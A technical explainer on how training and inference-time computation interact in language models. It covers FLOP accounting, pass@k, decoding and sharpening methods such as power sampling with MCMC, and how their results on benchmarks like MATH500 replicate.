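# How training and inference interact in deep networks

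## What training fixes and what inference can still change

Training sets a deep neural network's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. A large language model has billions of them. Inference is the use of the trained network on new inputs. For a long time, inference meant running the network once on each input and reading off the result. But the same trained language model often gives better answers when it computes for longer, when it runs many times, or when a different method turns its outputs into an answer. How much the extra computation helps depends on what the network learned in training, and developers now train networks partly so that they benefit more from it.

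### From parameters to an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are pieces of text about the size of a word or part of one. In a forward pass, the text so far goes through a stack of layers, which produces a probability for each token in the vocabulary that it comes next. In a transformer, the architecture behind most large language models, each layer combines attention, which lets a position draw on earlier ones, with a feed-forward block that processes each position separately. After each pass, a sampling rule picks one token and appends it to the text, and the network runs again. The network can process a whole prompt in one parallel step, as an article in ACM Queue explains, but it has to generate the answer token by token. An answer of 1,000 tokens takes about 1,000 passes in a row.

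Training fixes a function from a context to next-token probabilities. Whoever runs the network still decides what goes into the context, how to pick tokens from the probabilities, how many answers to draw and what to do with them. They can also alter the function itself by running some of the layers more than once or changing the weights during inference.

Training usually happens in stages. Pretraining produces a base model by training it to predict the next token in a very large body of text. For a sequence x₁ … x_T, it lowers the average of −log p(x_t | x₁ … x_{t−1}), which is small when the model gives high probability to the token that comes next. The objective does not depend on how, or how often, anyone will later sample from the model's probabilities.

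Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss as pretraining but trains on prompts paired with responses worth imitating. These responses can include long worked reasoning, often written by a stronger model.

In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own responses, a reward function scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more probable. The model is called a policy, meaning a probability distribution over responses to a prompt, and the objective is the expected reward under that distribution. If the reward comes from an automatic check, such as a unit test or a comparison with a known answer, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Unlike the other two stages, reinforcement learning includes inference, because the model must generate responses before it can learn from them.

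A common measure of what a policy can produce is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent samples is correct. If a single sample is correct with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p at 1 per cent, 100 samples give a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. Zhao (2026) derives this formula in *From Approximation to Emergence* but warns that real samples make correlated mistakes, so real pass@k curves are often shallower.

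On any one problem, the chance of failure falls exponentially with the number of samples. Progress across a set of problems is slower because the harder ones need many more samples. An even chance of success takes about 0.69/p samples, where p is the chance that a single sample is correct. That is 69 samples when p is one in a hundred and 6,900 when it is one in ten thousand. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) notes that once the easy problems are solved, each further one often takes exponentially more compute. Pass@k also counts a problem as solved if any sample is correct, so a person or a program still has to recognise the correct answer.

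### What each phase costs

Researchers compare the computation in training and inference by counting FLOPs, which are single arithmetic operations. For each token, a parameter in a weight matrix takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so a forward pass through a network with N parameters takes about 2N FLOPs per token. Training adds a backward pass to work out how to change each weight. For each weight matrix, this requires two more matrix products of the same size as the forward one. One gives the gradient for the weights, and the other carries the gradient back to the previous layer. The backward pass therefore adds about 4N FLOPs per token, bringing the total to about 6N, and training on D tokens takes about 6ND. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) sets out this accounting, and *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter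 of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, derives it product by product.

*NITP* (2026), a paper on a new pretraining objective, still uses the rule, with its factor of six, for a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model has many alternative feed-forward blocks and sends each token through only a few of them, so N in the formula must count only the parameters each token uses.

Chinchilla makes a convenient worked case, since its makers published both of the numbers that matter. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained this model of 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens:

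- Training: 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (1.4 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.9 × 10²³ FLOPs.
- One answer of 1,000 tokens: 2 × (70 × 10⁹) × 1,000 = 1.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs.

Training therefore took as much compute as generating 4.2 billion such answers. For a network of any size, training on D tokens takes as much compute as generating 3D tokens. If a procedure draws 1,000 answers to every question, inference will have used as much compute as training after 4.2 million questions, which is not many for a widely used service. Reading the prompt also takes 2N operations per token, which can exceed the compute used for the answer when the prompt is a long document.

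Reinforcement learning involves both rates. Generating each token of an attempt takes about 2N floating-point operations. If the attempt is then used in an update, each token takes another 6N, for a total of about 8N, not counting the compute for the reward.

The 2N rule leaves out the part of attention compute that grows with the length of the context. *How To Scale Your Model* gives the ratio of this part to the rest of the compute as T/8D, where T is the context length and D is the width of the network (the size of the vector that represents each token), not the amount of training data. At a width of about 8,000, the two parts become equal near 64,000 tokens. Since the context grows from nothing to its full length during generation, the ratio implies that one chain of 100,000 tokens takes roughly three quarters more compute than the 2N rule predicts, while a hundred separate answers of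 1,000 tokens take less than 1 per cent more. *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models* (2025) similarly criticises comparisons that match only token counts, because a long sequence of revisions takes much more compute than parallel samples with the same number of tokens.

FLOPs also don't measure time or memory. A hundred answers can be generated in parallel, but the steps of a single chain have to run one after another. The network also stores attention data for every token in its context, which can take up 8 gigabytes per sequence for a mid-sized model with a context of 8,000 tokens.

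### Six things that extra computation can act on

Methods that use extra computation at inference can be sorted into six families by what that computation acts on. Several entries in the last column of the table below follow the comparison of failure modes in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026).

| Extra computation acts on | Examples | What training must supply | Do weights change at inference? | What limits the gain |
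|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sampling distribution | Cutting off unlikely tokens; samplers that favour answers to which the model gives high probability as a whole | Probabilities that already rank good answers above bad ones | No | Good answers that the model rates as very unlikely stay out of reach |
| The choice among answers | Majority vote; best-of-N, which returns the answer a scorer rates highest | Varied attempts, some of them correct, and often a trained scorer | No | Errors that the samples share; mistakes by the scorer |
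| The length of written reasoning | Chain of thought, meaning intermediate reasoning in text; forcing it to run longer | Reasoning steps that make progress, and a learned stopping point | No | Early errors that carry forward; steps that only add noise |
| The number of passes through the layers | Looped transformers, which apply one block of layers several times | A block of layers trained for repeated use | No | Further passes stop helping and may hurt |
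| A whole draft answer | Critique and revision; diffusion models, which clean up a noisy draft | Skill at finding and repairing faults, or a trained denoiser | No | Faults the model cannot detect; revisions that spoil a correct draft |
| The context or the weights | Retrieved documents, examples and tool output in the prompt; test-time training, which updates weights on data available at inference | The ability to use new material in context; for updates, weights that a few steps can improve | Not for context; yes for test-time training | Irrelevant or wrong material; a learning signal that departs from the real task |

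The FLOP rules put these options on a common scale. With sixteen times the compute needed for one 1,000-token answer, a network can generate sixteen separate answers to choose from, or a single chain of reasoning 16,000 tokens long (with slightly more compute for attention). It could instead run every token of one answer through the whole stack of layers sixteen times, or write a draft and revise it about seven times if each revision first reprocesses the previous draft. Alternatively, it can process 15,000 tokens of documents before answering. Weight updates take three times as much compute per token, so the same compute allows training on only 5,000 tokens before the answer. The best option depends on the task and the network, and a network prepared for one option may gain nothing from another.

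The methods in the table need very different things from training. A base model with no training beyond pretraining is enough for reshaping the sampling distribution, and for a majority vote if its attempts vary enough. Best-of-N usually needs a verifier, which is anything that scores or checks an answer, and somebody has to train one unless the task comes with a proof checker or a set of tests. At the far end of the table, looping needs a network trained for it, because running an ordinary transformer's layers more times than in training gives the later layers inputs unlike those they were trained on.

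Some methods are close to the boundary between two families. Self-correction counts as longer reasoning when a model writes "wait, that is wrong" and continues in the same text, but as revision of a draft when a procedure hands back a finished answer for correction. Deciding how much computation to use on a given question is a control problem that arises in every family, so it has no row of its own in the table.

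Search has no row either, because it combines the methods in several rows. A search procedure keeps a set of unfinished answers, extends some of them, scores the results and drops the poor ones. It samples continuations, chooses among them and lengthens reasoning, all within a single answer. The scorer must also judge partial work. A noisy scorer does more harm here than when it scores only complete answers, because it can discard an unfinished branch that would have led to the solution.

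### Three relations between training and inference

*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an inference procedure by a curve G(B), the procedure's expected score on a set of tasks with a budget of B per task. A larger budget does not necessarily raise the score. If we write G_θ(B) for the curve of a network with weights θ, we can precisely describe three ways training and inference affect each other.

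**Inference can substitute for training.** A network trained with less compute can match the score of one trained with more if it uses more compute on each answer. In symbols, G_θ(B) = G_θ′(B′), where θ is the weights of the network trained with less compute, θ′ is the weights of the other, and the inference budget B is larger than B′. The exchange rate is the amount of extra inference that makes up for a given saving in training. It holds only for a particular task, score and procedure, and it doesn't exist if the first network's score levels off below the target as its budget grows. Whether the substitution saves money depends on how many questions the network answers, because training is paid for once and inference is paid for with every question.

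**Training can raise the return on inference.** The return is the difference G_θ(B) − G_θ(B₀), where B₀ is the budget of an ordinary single answer. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, made this relation famous. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (Ke, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) reproduces OpenAI's statement that o1 improved both with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent reasoning at inference. Since then, developers have built reasoning models with explicit controls for the reasoning budget. The two improvements reported for o1 do not establish that training raised the return, because both could occur if training improved performance equally at every inference budget. One has to show that performance rises more steeply with the inference budget after training.

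**Training can absorb the results of inference.** A model can be trained on the outputs of a procedure that uses a lot of compute at inference. At the ordinary budget B₀, the new weights θ′ then give results close to those the old weights θ gave at the high budget B, so G_θ′(B₀) approaches G_θ(B). This is distillation with the compute-heavy procedure as teacher. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 Go program, trained its network on the moves selected by tree search. With language models, the simplest version samples many solutions, keeps those that reach the right answer and fine-tunes on them. Ke and colleagues observe that many inference-scaling techniques can collect training data in this way. Absorption matters because the results of most extra inference are not kept, so the whole search has to be repeated when the same question comes up again.

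The same training run can increase the gain from extra inference on one problem and reduce it on another, as the pass@k formula shows. Suppose training raises the chance of solving a hard problem in one attempt from 0.01 to 1 per cent. The gain from drawing 100 samples instead of one then rises from about 1 percentage point to about 62. If training raises the chance on an easier problem from 1 to 50 per cent, the gain falls from about 62 points to 50, because the first sample is now correct half the time. In both cases, training improves the score with one sample and with 100. A benchmark average mixes the two effects, so a report that training "improved test-time scaling" means little without the distribution of problem difficulty.

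### How published schemes divide the field

The most widely repeated way to classify test-time scaling methods is by how the computation is arranged. *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes parallel scaling (several outputs are generated, then aggregated), sequential scaling (each step builds on the one before), hybrids of the two, and internal scaling. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) still uses the parallel, sequential and internal categories. The scheme is good for predicting delay because only parallel work can run simultaneously.

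The problem with this division is its internal category, which Zhang and colleagues define by a training step: a procedure turns a model M₀ into a model M₁, and M₁ then determines how long it reasons. Writing 20,000 tokens of reasoning counts as internal scaling if the model learned to do so, and as sequential scaling if a prompt or a controller made it continue. The computation may be identical in both cases, so classifying it requires knowing how the weights were trained. In the terms used above, internal scaling is training that raises the return on long reasoning, so the term describes a relation between training and inference rather than a kind of inference. The division also has no clear place for weight updates during inference.

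Hariri and colleagues avoid this problem by treating all possible texts as a tree that branches at each token. Compute can go into one path, into many complete paths, or into deciding which unfinished paths to extend, so the framework accounts for search. They also treat the decoding rule as changing the distribution that answers come from, and insist that evaluation applies to the entire system, including its prompt, scorer and stopping rule. But the framework covers only fixed models that write left to right, which excludes repeated layers, diffusion drafts and test-time training.

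In a survey published in September 2026, Niu and colleagues classify methods by whether the weights may change. They use "test-time scaling" for extra computation with frozen parameters and "test-time learning" for cases where feedback during deployment changes a state that the system later uses. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025) also limits test-time scaling to methods that leave the weights unchanged. But *A Survey of Test-Time Compute*, by Ji, Li and colleagues (2025), counts parameter updates as test-time compute, along with repeated sampling and tree search. The disagreement is mostly about terminology, but readers who compare results across these surveys need to know about it.

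The line drawn by Niu and colleagues marks a real difference, which is whether anything persists after the answer. They also come closest to the three relations. One of their categories covers using extra inference to produce learning signals, and another covers learning how to use inference. They separate both from "training-time amortization", where the benefit arrives only after a separate round of offline training. They place this last category, which is absorption, outside their subject. Their line also divides the context family. A document fetched for one question belongs to scaling, while the same document written into a memory for later questions moves towards learning, though no weight has changed. The broader usage of "test-time compute", which includes weight updates, counts all these options in one compute budget.

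A scheme from October 2026 comes from outside language modelling. Ning, Biloš and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute for Tabular Foundation Models*, study networks that predict missing entries in tables of data, and write the whole inference procedure as one formula:

ŷ(x) = R_w({ f_θₘ(x; gₘ(D, x)) }), for m = 1 … M

Here D is the labelled data, gₘ builds a context from it, f_θₘ is the network with its pretrained or adapted weights, and R_w combines the M predictions. Changing θ is adaptation, changing the pool of predictions or R_w is aggregation, and changing g is context construction. Each factor can vary while the others stay fixed, a separation most language-model studies lack. On the paper's benchmark, adaptation alone gained 26 Elo points (a rating based on head-to-head wins), aggregation alone gained 67, and the two together gained 93, the sum of the separate gains. Adaptation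 took 6.6 GPU-hours and aggregation took 248. Because a tabular network writes no text, the scheme has no term for the length of reasoning or for revising a draft, and it also has none for repeated layers. The scheme corresponds to the second and sixth rows of the table.

*Interaction Scaling* (2026) draws a distinction that cuts across all of these, including the six families, based on where the information in the extra computation comes from. Longer reasoning and repeated sampling are internal (in a different sense from that of Zhang and colleagues) because they draw only on the frozen weights and the prompt. Running a program and feeding the result into the next attempt is external, since the result reflects what the program did and not what the model expected. The six-family classification includes outside information only where tool output enters the context, but a verifier can also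 bring in small amounts. A unit test that picks one answer out of 64 contributes at most six bits through that choice, whereas an error message can point to the line that failed.

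## Changing how answers are sampled from a trained model

Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning both use maximum likelihood, which trains the model to match the distribution of continuations rather than to pick the best one. If 70 per cent of the texts that begin a certain way continue with one word and 30 per cent with another, the loss is lowest when the model gives the two words probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. In general, let q be the true distribution of continuations and p the model's. The average loss, −Σ q log p, is the sum of the entropy of q, which training can't change, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ q log(q/p). The KL divergence measures how far p is from q and is zero only when p equals q. Training therefore pulls the model towards the whole mix of continuations, including rare and wrong ones, and a decoding rule has to turn that mix into one text.

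### Why the most probable sequence can be a poor one

An obvious rule is to return the mode, the most probable sequence. There are too many possible sequences to check them all, so beam search approximates the mode. At each step, it extends K partial sequences with possible next tokens and keeps the K most probable results. With K = 1, this is greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step.

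Machine translation relied on beam search, but a more thorough search could make translations worse. The survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) shows English–German quality peaking at a beam size of 10 and then falling as the translations become too short. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) built an exact search algorithm and found that the model's most probable translation was empty for more than half of the test sentences, so beam search had worked partly because it failed to find the most probable translation.

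Length is one cause, because each further token multiplies the probability by a number below one. The many good long translations also split their probability among themselves, so a very short output can be more probable than any one of them. Even among sequences of the same length, the most probable one can be atypical. If a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, which practically never happens. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) found that maximising probability in open-ended writing produced bland or incoherent text that often repeated itself in loops.

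One remedy, unlikelihood training, changes the training objective instead of the sampling method. *Straight to the Gradient* (2021) describes it as adding a penalty −α Σ log(1 − p(c)) over unwanted tokens c, so that the model gives them less probability.

The problem is milder for recent models on questions with one right answer. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3-4B-Base scored 16.7 per cent with greedy decoding and 10.0 per cent with ordinary sampling on the 2024 AIME, a hard American mathematics competition. However, Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, found that beam search was often less accurate than simple low-temperature sampling.

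### Temperature, top-k and nucleus sampling

The standard decoding rules change the next-token distribution at each step and then sample from it. Temperature τ rescales every token's probability p(v):

p_τ(v) = p(v)^(1/τ) / Σ_u p(u)^(1/τ)

A temperature of τ = 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and as τ approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding. If three tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a temperature of 0.5 squares and renormalizes them to about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11, and every token can still be sampled.

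Truncation removes tokens altogether. It keeps a set S and renormalises:

p_S(v) = p(v) / Σ_{u in S} p(u) if v is in S, and 0 otherwise

Top-k sampling draws from the k most probable tokens. Nucleus sampling, also called top-p, draws from the smallest set of tokens whose total probability passes a threshold such as 0.95. As *What Do You Get When You Cross Beam Search with Nucleus Sampling?* (2021) points out, top-k does not account for how uncertain the model is. When one token has probability 0.97, top-50 still keeps 49 others, while nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.95 keeps only that one.

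A small error rate per token adds up over a long answer. If unsuitable tokens hold 1 per cent of the probability at each step, a 500-token answer has a 99 per cent chance of containing at least one. Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, proved that excluding tokens below a probability threshold can guarantee that every sampled token has nonzero probability under the true distribution. This guarantee covers only whether text is plausible, so a sampled step in a proof can still be wrong. Zenn and Geiping compared eight decoding methods on six benchmarks and found that no method reliably beat low-temperature sampling, even with each method's best setting chosen in hindsight.

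### The distribution that reward training aims for

Reinforcement learning starts from a base distribution π₀ and a reward r(y) for each complete answer y. To stop the policy π from drifting too far, the objective often includes a KL penalty of strength β:

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y))

The optimum has a closed form. Define

π\*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)

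Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β log(π\*(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z. Put this into the objective, and the π₀ terms cancel:

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π\*)

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is largest when π = π\*. The best policy is therefore the base distribution multiplied by exp(r/β) and renormalised. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets π₀ as a prior and the exponential as evidence, which makes π\* the posterior.

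Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and the base model is correct 1 per cent of the time. With β = 0.2, the formula multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e⁵, about 148, which raises its probability to 60 per cent. The correct answers keep the same relative probabilities, and an answer with zero probability under the base model stays at zero.

The derivation does not require training. A sampler can draw an answer from the base model, keep it with probability exp((r − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest possible reward, and otherwise draw again. The answers it keeps follow π\* exactly. In the example this takes 60 draws on average. If the base model were correct once in a million attempts, reaching the same 60 per cent accuracy would take about 600,000 draws. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) uses the equivalence to simulate reinforcement learning for agents treated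 as black boxes.

Sampling from π\* token by token would avoid the wasted draws, but it requires weighting each token by its base probability times the average of exp(r/β) over all possible continuations, and the number of continuations grows exponentially with the remaining length. Training builds an approximation of those averages into the model's parameters, so inference then needs only one sample and no reward. However, training has to find rewarded answers first, and in practice it reaches π\* only approximately.

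### Raising whole answers to a power

The model's own log-probability can take the place of an external reward. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, set r(y) = β(α − 1) log π₀(y). Then exp(r/β) is π₀(y)^(α−1), and the optimum becomes

π_α(y) = π₀(y)^α / Σ π₀(y′)^α

This is the power distribution. When α is above 1, it sharpens the base distribution by moving probability towards answers that were already likely under the model.

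Sampling each token at a low temperature τ = 1/α is different from sampling whole sequences in proportion to their probability raised to the power α. Suppose a first token A has probability 0.4 and only one continuation, while B has probability 0.6 spread evenly over ten continuations, so each complete answer through B has probability 0.06. With α = 2, squaring the probabilities of whole sequences gives A a weight of 0.4² = 0.16 and B a weight of 10 × 0.06² = 0.036, so A's probability rises to 0.16/0.196, or about 0.82. Squaring the first-token probabilities instead gives weights of 0.16 and 0.36, so A's probability falls to about 0.31.

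The power distribution weights a token by raising the probability of each sequence that continues from it to the power α and adding the results, while low-temperature sampling adds the probabilities first and then raises the sum to α. Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026) proved in *Scalable Power Sampling* that the two weights differ by one factor per token, ζ = Σ p(continuation | token)^α. With α = 2, ζ is 1 for token A, which has one certain continuation, and 10 × 0.1² = 0.1 for token B, which has ten equally likely ones. Low-temperature sampling leaves this factor out, so it doesn't favor a token that leads to one confident continuation over an equally probable token that leads to many weak ones.

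A toy problem in the paper shows how sampling from the power distribution could help with reasoning. A model starts by guessing 60 per cent of the time and by planning 40 per cent of the time. Guessing gives the right answer in 55 per cent of cases and planning in 95 per cent, so ordinary sampling is correct 71 per cent of the time. With α = 4, low temperature reaches only 74 per cent because it favours guessing, while the power distribution reaches 86 per cent. The example assumes that the better method also leads to more concentrated continuations, which isn't true of every problem.

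### Karan and Du's sampler

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, made this a practical method for language models. They used Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which makes random changes to a current candidate according to a rule that brings the candidates closer to the target distribution over many steps. With α = 4 and answers of up to 3,072 tokens, their procedure runs as follows:

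1. Extend the text by a block of 192 tokens, sampling from the base model at temperature 0.25.
2. Pick a position anywhere in the text so far, uniformly at random. Keep what comes before it and regenerate the rest, up to the end of the current block.
3. Compare the new text x′ with the old text x, and accept x′ with probability min{1, [p(x′)/p(x)]^α × q(x|x′)/q(x′|x)}. The first ratio favours the more probable text. In the second, q is the chance of proposing one text from the other, and the ratio corrects for the proposal's own preferences.
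4. If the new text fails, keep the old one. Do steps 2 and 3 ten times.
5. Add the next block, and continue until the answer ends.

The sum over all sequences, which nobody can compute, cancels in step 3. The procedure needs no verifier and returns one answer.

Karan and Du compared it with training the same models on the MATH training problems using GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. The benchmarks were MATH500 (competition mathematics), HumanEval (164 short programming tasks) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). Each score is the percentage of questions answered correctly, with one answer per question.

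| Model | Benchmark | Base | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| | HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| | GPQA | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| | HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| | GPQA | 27.8 | 30.3 | 31.8 | 35.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
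| | HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |
| | GPQA | 27.3 | 29.3 | 36.4 | 35.9 |

On mathematics, power sampling came within four points of GRPO for the two Qwen models. But low temperature alone, which needs no extra computation, accounts for 62 to 77 per cent of the gain over the base score on MATH500. Little can be learned from the comparison on Phi, because GRPO barely improved that model on mathematics and made it worse on code. The coding gains are also uncertain. *Power-SMC* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, 2026) measured ordinary sampling from Qwen2.5-7B at 64.0 per cent on HumanEval, almost twice Karan and Du's figure, so the scores probably depend heavily on the evaluation set-up.

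Power sampling's stronger result is the diversity of its answers. On MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, its pass@k was higher than GRPO's for every k greater than 1 and eventually matched the base model's, while GRPO's levelled off as k grew.

Each step regenerates half the text on average, so an answer of T tokens requires generating about N·T/(4B) times the usual number of tokens, where N is the number of steps per block and B is the block size. That is 8.84 times at the average MATH500 length of 679 tokens and 40 times at 3,072 tokens. Karan and Du compare this amount of generation to one epoch of GRPO training with eight attempts per problem on a dataset of the same size, but the sampler repeats the work for every question.

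### Faster samplers

The MCMC steps also have to run one after another. In Azizi and colleagues' tests on MATH500, MCMC took 16 to 28 times as long as ordinary decoding. Their alternative, Power-SMC, generates 64 candidates in parallel at temperature 1/α, weights each by how well it fits the power distribution, and occasionally replaces low-weight candidates with copies of high-weight ones. With Qwen2.5-7B, it scored 71.5 per cent on MATH500, compared with 70.6 per cent for MCMC, and took 1.6 times as long as ordinary decoding. It still generates tokens for all 64 candidates, about seven times as many as Karan and Du estimate for their sampler. Its speed advantage comes from running the candidates in parallel, so it would shrink on a server that is already at full capacity.

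Ji and colleagues estimate the factor ζ directly, by sampling short continuations of each promising candidate. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, this cut the time per problem from 2.5 minutes to 0.22 and raised the score from 74.8 to 75.8 per cent, though a plain majority vote over 16 answers reached 78.9. On a model trained with GRPO, their sampler added only one point on MATH500 (49.2 to 50.2), as one would expect if the training had already sharpened the distribution.

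Other groups kept MCMC and changed where it cuts the text. A uniformly random cut rarely revisits an early decision. If the model chooses induction at token 20 of a 600-token proof, only about one cut in thirty falls early enough to undo that choice. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, cut where the model's uncertainty about the next token jumps. They proved that, in a simplified model of reasoning, the number of steps needed then grows with the number of decisions instead of the number of tokens. With roughly matched token budgets, their sampler beat best-of-N in most settings. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, likewise resample mostly at uncertain points and skip nearly determined text. *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply* (2026) runs a mildly sharpened chain alongside a strongly sharpened one and lets them swap states.

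Training can also build the effect of a sampling method into a model's weights. *Sharpen Without Search* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on answers it generated during training, weighted by a frozen teacher's power distribution. With one ordinary generation per problem, the trained model beat published power sampling with 64 candidates by 2.4 points on MATH500 and by 3.5 points on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems.

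### Failed replications and a doubtful target

Zhang and colleagues ran Karan and Du's sampler with its original exponent, number of blocks and number of steps, but allowed 8,192 tokens and used harder problems. On MATH-500 it raised Qwen3-4B-Base from 71.1 to 73.5 per cent, while reinforcement learning reached 84.4. On the 2024 AIME it scored 9.6 per cent, compared with 16.7 for greedy decoding and 23.1 for the reinforcement-learning model. It matched greedy decoding on the 2025 problems, but with the 8-billion-parameter model it scored below greedy decoding in both years. The share of AIME responses without a final answer rose from 12.2 to 22.4 per cent, and the share ending in repetition roughly doubled.

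These results are evidence against the sampler at this length, but exact samples from the power distribution could perform differently. Zhou and colleagues report gains on the 2026 AIME with better-placed cuts, so the failure may be partly due to chains that never reach the target distribution.

Talwar and colleagues doubt that any of the samplers reach their target distribution. When they examined Power-SMC with 64 candidates, the final candidates came from only six distinct beginnings, and changing α hardly affected how probable the answers were. They also tested a much simpler procedure that keeps and duplicates the most probable partial answers every 64 tokens. With base Qwen2.5-7B, it scored 70.0 per cent on MATH500, against 70.6 for Power-SMC. These results suggest that most of the benefit comes from selecting high-probability text.

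They then trained models directly towards the power distribution, which removes the sampling error. This gave the best scores of any method they tried on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with 78.4 per cent on MATH500 and 41.0 per cent on GPQA. On Phi it did worse than Power-SMC on MATH500, and the base Qwen model collapsed into very short outputs. Short answers have high total probability, as they do in machine translation. The imperfect samplers had avoided them because they did not sample accurately from the power distribution, much as beam search avoided short translations by failing to find the most probable output.

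### When sharpening helps and when it entrenches an error

Sharpening works well when the correct answer is more likely than any single wrong answer but less likely than all the wrong answers combined. For example, if the correct answer has probability 0.2 and eighty wrong answers have probability 0.01 each, squaring these probabilities and rescaling them to sum to 1 raises the chance of sampling the correct answer from 20 to 83 per cent.

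Zenn and Geiping show that as α rises, the expected value of any feature of the answer changes at a rate equal to its covariance with log-probability under the current sharpened distribution. Accuracy on a problem therefore improves only while correct answers have a higher average log-probability than wrong ones. They found that correct answers often do have higher log-probability across different questions in a benchmark, mostly because models are more confident on questions they get right. But a sampler has to choose among answers to the same question, and there the correlations between log-probability and correctness were spread evenly around zero. MATH500 was the only one of their six benchmarks with a positive average correlation, and most of the evidence for power sampling comes from it. The correlation was stronger on questions that the model already answered correctly more often,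 so sharpening is least reliable on the questions the model most often gets wrong.

Raising α can also make a wrong answer win a majority vote even as accuracy on single samples improves. Suppose two derivations of the correct answer have probability 0.15 each, one wrong derivation has 0.18, and the rest is spread over hundreds of unlikely answers. The correct answer leads by 30 per cent to 18. At α = 4 its share rises to 49 per cent, but the wrong answer's share rises to 51. A majority vote is now more likely to be wrong than right, and adding more votes makes the error more certain. At α = 8 the correct answer's share falls back to 32 per cent.

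*More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (Yang, Sun and Ma, 2026) reports this effect in real models. Taking a majority vote over eight power samples with α = 4, instead of eight ordinary samples, lowered accuracy in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark, by as much as 18.5 points. Pass@k does not detect this drop because it ignores how much support the most common wrong answer has.

They also showed that the same exponent α can barely change the distribution of answers on one problem and almost collapse it onto a single answer on another. For α close to 1, the distance between the sharpened and original distributions is about (α − 1)²/2 times the variance of the answers' log-probabilities. *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning* (2026) replaces the fixed exponent of 4 with an adaptive one, which raised MATH500 scores by between 2.8 and 6.6 points across three models. Running more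 MCMC steps than the usual ten brought no consistent improvement.

Strong sharpening from the first token can make models trained to reason at length stop reasoning early. Azizi and colleagues found that low temperature cut Qwen3-4B's HumanEval score from 46.8 to 40.8 per cent. Power-SMC, which raised the sharpening exponent gradually over the first 100 tokens, reached 50.6 per cent.

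## Generating many answers and choosing among them

Sharpening changes which answers a model tends to give. An inference procedure can instead leave the model's distribution over answers unchanged, draw many answers from it and return one. This works if at least one answer is correct and the selection rule picks a correct one. Extra samples raise the chance that a correct answer is available, but they can make the selection worse.

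### How pass@k grows on one problem and on many

On one problem, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k, because all k independent attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. On a benchmark of M problems, it is the average:

pass@k = 1 − (1/M) Σ (1 − p_i)^k

The averaging across problems has to come last, after computing each problem's chance of being solved. Suppose one problem has p = 0.5 and another has p = 0.01. After 100 attempts, the model has almost certainly solved the first, and it has solved the second with probability 1 − 0.99^100, or 0.63. The mean is 0.82. Averaging the success rates first gives p = 0.255, and 1 − 0.745^100 equals 1 to twelve decimal places. In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) proved that averaging first always overestimates the result when difficulty varies, and that the error grows with the spread of difficulty.

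Real pass@k curves can therefore be shallow even if attempts at the same problem are independent. Bay and Yearick examined five sessions in which a small Llama model attempted each problem 256 times. A problem's success rate hardly changed between sessions, and nearly all the correlation in the pooled results came from some problems being harder than others.

The shape of the curve depends on how many very hard problems there are. After k attempts, the unsolved problems are mostly those whose success rate per attempt, p, is below about 1/k. If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average failure rate is the integral of (1 − p)^k over p, which is 1/(k + 1). The average therefore falls only as fast as 1/k, even though each problem's failure rate falls exponentially.

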